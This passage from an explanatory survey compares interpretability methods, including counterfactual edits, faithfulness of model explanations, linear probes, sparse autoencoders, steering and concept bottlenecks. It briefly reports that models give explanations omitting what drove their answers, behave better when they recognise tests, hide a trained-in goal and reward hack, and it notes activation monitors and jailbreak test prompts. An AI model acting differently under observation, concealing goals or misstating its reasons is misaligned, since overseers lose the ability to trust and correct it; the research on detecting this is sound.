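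The better benchmark therefore depends on the question. CEBaB is closer to the booking site's case, because the site wants to know how a sentence about noise affects the model's output when the rest of the review stays the same. LIBERTy suits someone who asks how the ratings would differ if the restaurants were quieter, a change that might also improve the ambiance.

The best matching method's average error also understates its error on a rented model. The error was 0.16 for a small classifier trained on the same task as the matching network, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. A site with only a few concepts to test could have its staff rewrite 30 reviews by hand instead of relying on these estimates.

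### Comparing the effects with the model's stated reasons

A language model can also explain its rating in words, but the explanation may leave out something that influenced the rating. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman in 70%, and its explanations never mentioned gender.

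Their method measures this concept by concept, using only the model's written responses. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions with each concept changed or removed. The effect of concept *C* is the average change in the distribution of answers:

effect(*C*) = average over the new versions *x′* of *D*_KL(*P*(answer | *x′*) ‖ *P*(answer | *x*))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*_KL is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second language model also counts how often the explanations cite *C* as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their citation rates, so faithfulness here means that the stated reasons match the concepts that affect the answer.

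One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o gave these results:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The faithfulness score was −0.34. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. Without the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations left out the influence of safety training, which makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity.

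Across 30 such questions, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely (0.42–1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24–0.86 for GPT-4o), so the models can't be ranked by these scores. The results for single concepts are more useful because they show which reasons a user should distrust.

### Queries, faulty edits and hidden causes

Each of the four aspects in a review can change to two other values, so each review gives nine texts to query, the original and eight edits. For 30 reviews, that is 270 queries if the interface returns probabilities. If the interface returns only a rating that varies from run to run, and the site collects 50 responses per text as Matton and colleagues did, the total is 13,500 queries.

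A targeted investigation is cheaper. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent edit prompts to look for the causes of a model's odd behaviour. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. An investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one to two dollars.

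Edits can also change too much. In the social bias questions that Matton and colleagues used, the answer options often describe the people, so editing a description can change the options too. The same choice then counts as a different answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) avoids this by calling the people "Person 1" and "Person 2".

A more general safeguard is to check every edit. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) keep an edit only if it changed the intended concept and at most one or two others, and they retry up to five times. The model being explained both writes and checks the edits, so if it misreads a concept, its check can miss the error. The booking site should have a different model or a person check the edits.

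Asking the rented model which small edit would change its answer is also unreliable. In an income prediction task in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), 97% of the edits that models proposed changed their answers, but only 36% did when the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would do so.

Even an edit that changes only the intended concept can fail to show that concept's effect. If a review says that the waiter was rude and that the writer left no tip, removing either remark may not change the rating, because the other still indicates bad service. Changing both together would reveal the effect, and Matton and colleagues suggest such joint edits to handle correlated concepts.

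Edits also can't show what the model represents internally. A zero effect for noise could mean that the model doesn't represent noise, or that it does but doesn't use it. Some possible causes can't be edited cleanly, such as an internal representation of the prompt as a test that never appears in the output. Tools that read activations might help there, but in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, three such tools did not help an AI agent predict which edits would change a model's behaviour.

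## Open-weight language models: probes, sparse autoencoders or a built-in concept layer

Suppose a software company runs a chatbot on its own computers using an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download. Unlike the booking site with its rented model, this company can read the model's activations and retrain it. The company needs to know when a user is asking for help with something harmful.

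The choice of method depends on mostly the same questions as for image classifiers. If the company has labelled prompts, it can compute a direction for "harmful intent". Without labels, it can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits the activations into thousands of directions that someone then has to name. If it is willing to retrain the model, it can build in a layer of concepts. Most direct comparisons are between the first two options, and the labelled direction has usually performed better.

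### A direction from labelled prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token in every layer. To get a direction for harmful intent, the company can average the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract:

*w* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using this difference of means to compute a concept activation vector (CAV). A linear probe trained on the same examples gives another direction for the concept.

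Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along this direction. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2, so the new prompt's score is slightly closer to the harmless average.

The company can also use the direction to change what the model writes, which researchers call steering. It adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

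*a′* = *a* + *αw*

With *α* = −2, the activations (2, 1) become (0.8, −0.6), and the score for harmful intent falls from 2.0 to 0.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where steering was useful. The rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test", which removed part of that effect, and the rate rose to about 8%.

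### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of almost exactly the company's problem. They compared linear probes with SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model, using harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary requests from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training) to some of the harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

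The training set had 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that the training data did not include.

For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the *k* SAE directions that best separated the two groups and trained a classifier on those scores alone. The linear probe, which uses every activation, worked better on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe that uses every activation can pick up accidental patterns, while the SAE probes rely on a few meaningful concepts. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE direction could not fit even the training data. About 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

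Part of the reason is that an SAE loses information when it rebuilds the activations. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also consider that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that this SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

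The linear probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for an SAE to do better. The test shows that the company should start with a linear probe, but a task on which linear probes perform poorly would be a better test of SAEs.

### Scarce, noisy and shifted labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They then made the labels worse in several ways. They worked mainly with the same Gemma model.

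Comparing many SAE probes with one baseline would favour SAEs, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, tested it on new data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. For noisy and shifted labels, where the validation data would be misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

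| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Good labels | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced labels | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No meaningful improvement |
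| Shifted data | Eight datasets with changes such as a new language | Usually worse |

An SAE direction can detect less than its description suggests. One direction described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A company with users in several languages would have to test for this.

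Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single biology dataset. They took each direction's highest score over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. With the highest scores, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the baseline can use the whole prompt too. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two directions:

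score = Σₜ softmaxₜ(*xₜ* · *q*) × (*xₜ* · *v*)

Here *xₜ* is the list of activations for token *t*. The direction *q* sets how much each token counts, with weights that add up to 1, and *v* measures the concept. Once this probe was included, SAEs won on only 8.7% of datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which early gains for SAEs disappeared after the researchers had worked on a strong baseline.

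Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones tended to do slightly better on these tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe little advantage.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A probe for harmful intent is useful for monitoring, but the company may also want to change the chatbot's answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for both tasks on two Gemma 2 models. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of SAE directions. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the researchers used 144 examples per concept for training, some with the concept and some without. The data cost less than $0.00006 per example,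 or under a cent per concept.

In the steering test, each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both tasks. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights.

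| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE direction chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

The steering scores are low in absolute terms. An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five out of six SAE-steered answers got a zero on at least one of the three ratings. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt worked best, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

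The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but was worse than the SAE at steering. A direction that separates two groups of texts may not be one the model uses to produce them, so a company that wants both detection and steering should test them separately.

In the detection tests, counting words did almost as well as reading activations, evidently because the language model that wrote the examples used telltale words. An AUC of 0.94 on these texts therefore doesn't show that a method can detect a concept expressed indirectly, as harmful intent often is.

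### Good directions with poor descriptions

The two SAE rows in the table use the same autoencoder but choose the direction differently. Detection was poor (0.695) when the direction was chosen by its description, but nearly as good as with a probe (0.917) when it was chosen using the training examples. Much of the detection problem therefore lies in the descriptions, which a language model writes from the texts that most activate each direction. Wu and colleagues say that these descriptions often focus on single words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

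That doesn't explain the steering results, since choosing directions with the training examples did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that a better selection procedure does improve it. With a supervised method for choosing and labelling directions, their SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This improves on the original result, but LoRA scored well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' tests. Supervision also removes one reason for using an SAE, which is that it needs no labels.

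Two directions with almost the same description can also have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two "green" directions were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second direction concerned the colour codes used in web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this direction changed the answer to the code for blue.

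To tell such directions apart, Goel and colleagues look at which later directions each one is connected to. They tested this on ten groups of three to five similar directions. In each group, only one direction affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the directions in each group, and the table shows where it placed that direction, from 0 for first to 1 for last. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

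| Information given for each direction | Average position |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but the ranking was still far from perfect, and ten groups is a small sample. Finding out whether a direction affects the output requires changing the direction and observing the result.

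The average quality of an SAE's descriptions can also be misleading. Suppose 900 directions have good descriptions, scoring 0.8, but each is active on only 0.1% of tokens. Another 100 have bad descriptions, scoring 0.2, and each is active on 10% of tokens. The plain average is 0.74. But a typical token activates about ten directions with bad descriptions and one with a good description, so the average weighted by frequency is 0.25. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted average as well.

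In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata doubts that a separate dictionary of directions is necessary. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because of polysemantic units, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that such units mostly resulted from fixable flaws in early networks and in the tools for studying them. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the units in the last layer of an image network became easy to interpret. He reports that most units in language models are understandable too. If he is right, the company could inspect the units themselves, much as Network Dissection does for images. He presents his view as a working hypothesis, and it would need the same kind of comparison that SAEs went through.

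### Concepts that nobody thought to label

All the tests so far start with a known concept and measure how well each method finds or changes it, which suits labelled directions. But the company can't label examples of a problem it hasn't thought of, and discovering such problems is the main remaining argument for SAEs.

Smith and colleagues found a spurious correlation in their own data when they noticed that one of the SAE directions that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat every question as safe. They removed such differences before training any probes, so the SAE accounts for some of the near-perfect linear probe's success on unfamiliar prompts.

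Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One SAE direction separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but mostly responded to full stops. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers later reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. This method is useful for the company, although an ordinary probe combines in one direction patterns that an SAE can list separately.

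In a third dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, one SAE direction often responded to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the SAE direction was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, but the two were about equally accurate across all sentences. The experiment with noisy labels had flipped labels at random, which is less harmful than errors that follow a pattern, so it may not have revealed this kind of advantage.

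In these cases, the researchers still began with a labelled dataset. In a harder test of discovery, teams had to find a goal that other researchers had trained a model to hide. According to the March 2025 research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team that could use the model only through its interface failed. Researchers later compared eight techniques and rated SAE analysis and a search of the training data the most effective, but they already knew the hidden goal. The round-up also notes that the artificial training documents made the cause easier to find than it would be in a real model.

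Smith and colleagues reduced their work on SAEs after they and other groups got similar results. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and consider them worth keeping as one tool among several.

### Translating activations into text

An SAE gives the company a list of numbered directions, each with a short and possibly wrong description. A newer approach turns the activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model:

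1. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the original ones.

The design resembles an SAE, but with text in place of the list of concept scores. It needs no concept labels and is not limited to a fixed list of concepts. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they could reveal an occupation that the user had only implied.

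Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the activations represented the situation as a test although the model's written output did not mention this, and they supported these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

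The main weakness is that training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or understandable descriptions. It could lead the two copies to use wording that carries information for the second copy but misleads a person, which would be a form of leakage. A description therefore needs checking with another method. The company could try this approach without training its own version, because Anthropic has released its training code and some trained versions for open-weight models.

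The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that translates a layer's activations into words instead of sentences. It estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output, averages this over many tokens and uses the result to make the translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Both versions need only one matrix multiplication per layer, so they take much less computation than having a second language model write a description.

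These tools have become more important because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain a model's mechanisms fully, in understandable parts. In December 2026 it announced that it now focuses more on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

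Probes remain the natural choice for detecting a known problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (scoring well by cheating instead of doing the task). Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding fits earlier evidence that linear probes are accurate and need little compute. A company using an open-weight model could run a probe for harmful intent on every prompt and save the slower text descriptions for conversations that the probe flags or that staff can't explain.

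### Building concepts into a language model

A bottleneck builds a concept layer into the model, so the company would not have to search for concepts afterwards. In a text classifier, this layer sits between the language model and the final layer. A classifier that sorts support messages might use concepts such as "asks for a refund" or "mentions a deadline", which staff could correct by hand.

Labelling the concepts is difficult. Some earlier designs used human labels or had GPT-4 label every text for each concept, which would take 50 million judgements for 100 concepts and 500,000 texts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids using GPT-4 for this step, which makes the design practical for datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Each unit in its concept layer learns one chosen concept.

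Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a labelling method that needs little computation. Their classifier sorts news articles by topic, using a short summary and a photograph. Claude wrote the list of concepts. Smaller models turned every text, photograph and concept into a list of numbers, and the similarity between a concept's list and that of a text or photograph served as the concept label. This takes one computation per text and one per concept, not one for every pair. A basic version of the bottleneck was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck.

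The loss of accuracy is tiny, but in the basic version the concepts that the model predicted worst also leaked the most information about the topic. Moreau and colleagues therefore added a penalty for leakage and replaced the final layer's fixed weights with curves:

topic score = *s* × Σᵢ *φᵢ*(*cᵢ*)

Each curve *φᵢ* shows how concept *i* affects the topic at every level of its score *cᵢ*, and *s* sets the overall scale. A user can still inspect the curves one by one. The combination gave the best balance of accuracy, concept prediction and leakage in their tests. But they measured concept prediction against the similarity scores, so a good result there shows agreement with the labelling models, but not necessarily with a person.

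It is harder to build a concept layer into a chatbot than into a classifier, because choosing the next word requires grammar, names, facts and the context of the conversation, which no short list of concepts can supply. A practical design has to let other information bypass the named concepts, as the residual term does in a post-hoc CBM, so the concepts can't fully explain the answer. The company could still lower a "harmful advice" unit while the chatbot writes. This is the same operation as steering, except that the model has been trained for it.

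*AxBench* did not include a model with a concept layer, so it offers no evidence that this control is better than prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. A linear probe already detects harmful requests accurately and leaves the chatbot unchanged, so retraining is hard to justify for this task. The concept layer suits the classifier that sorts support messages better, because the staff who use it need to see and correct the reasons for each answer.
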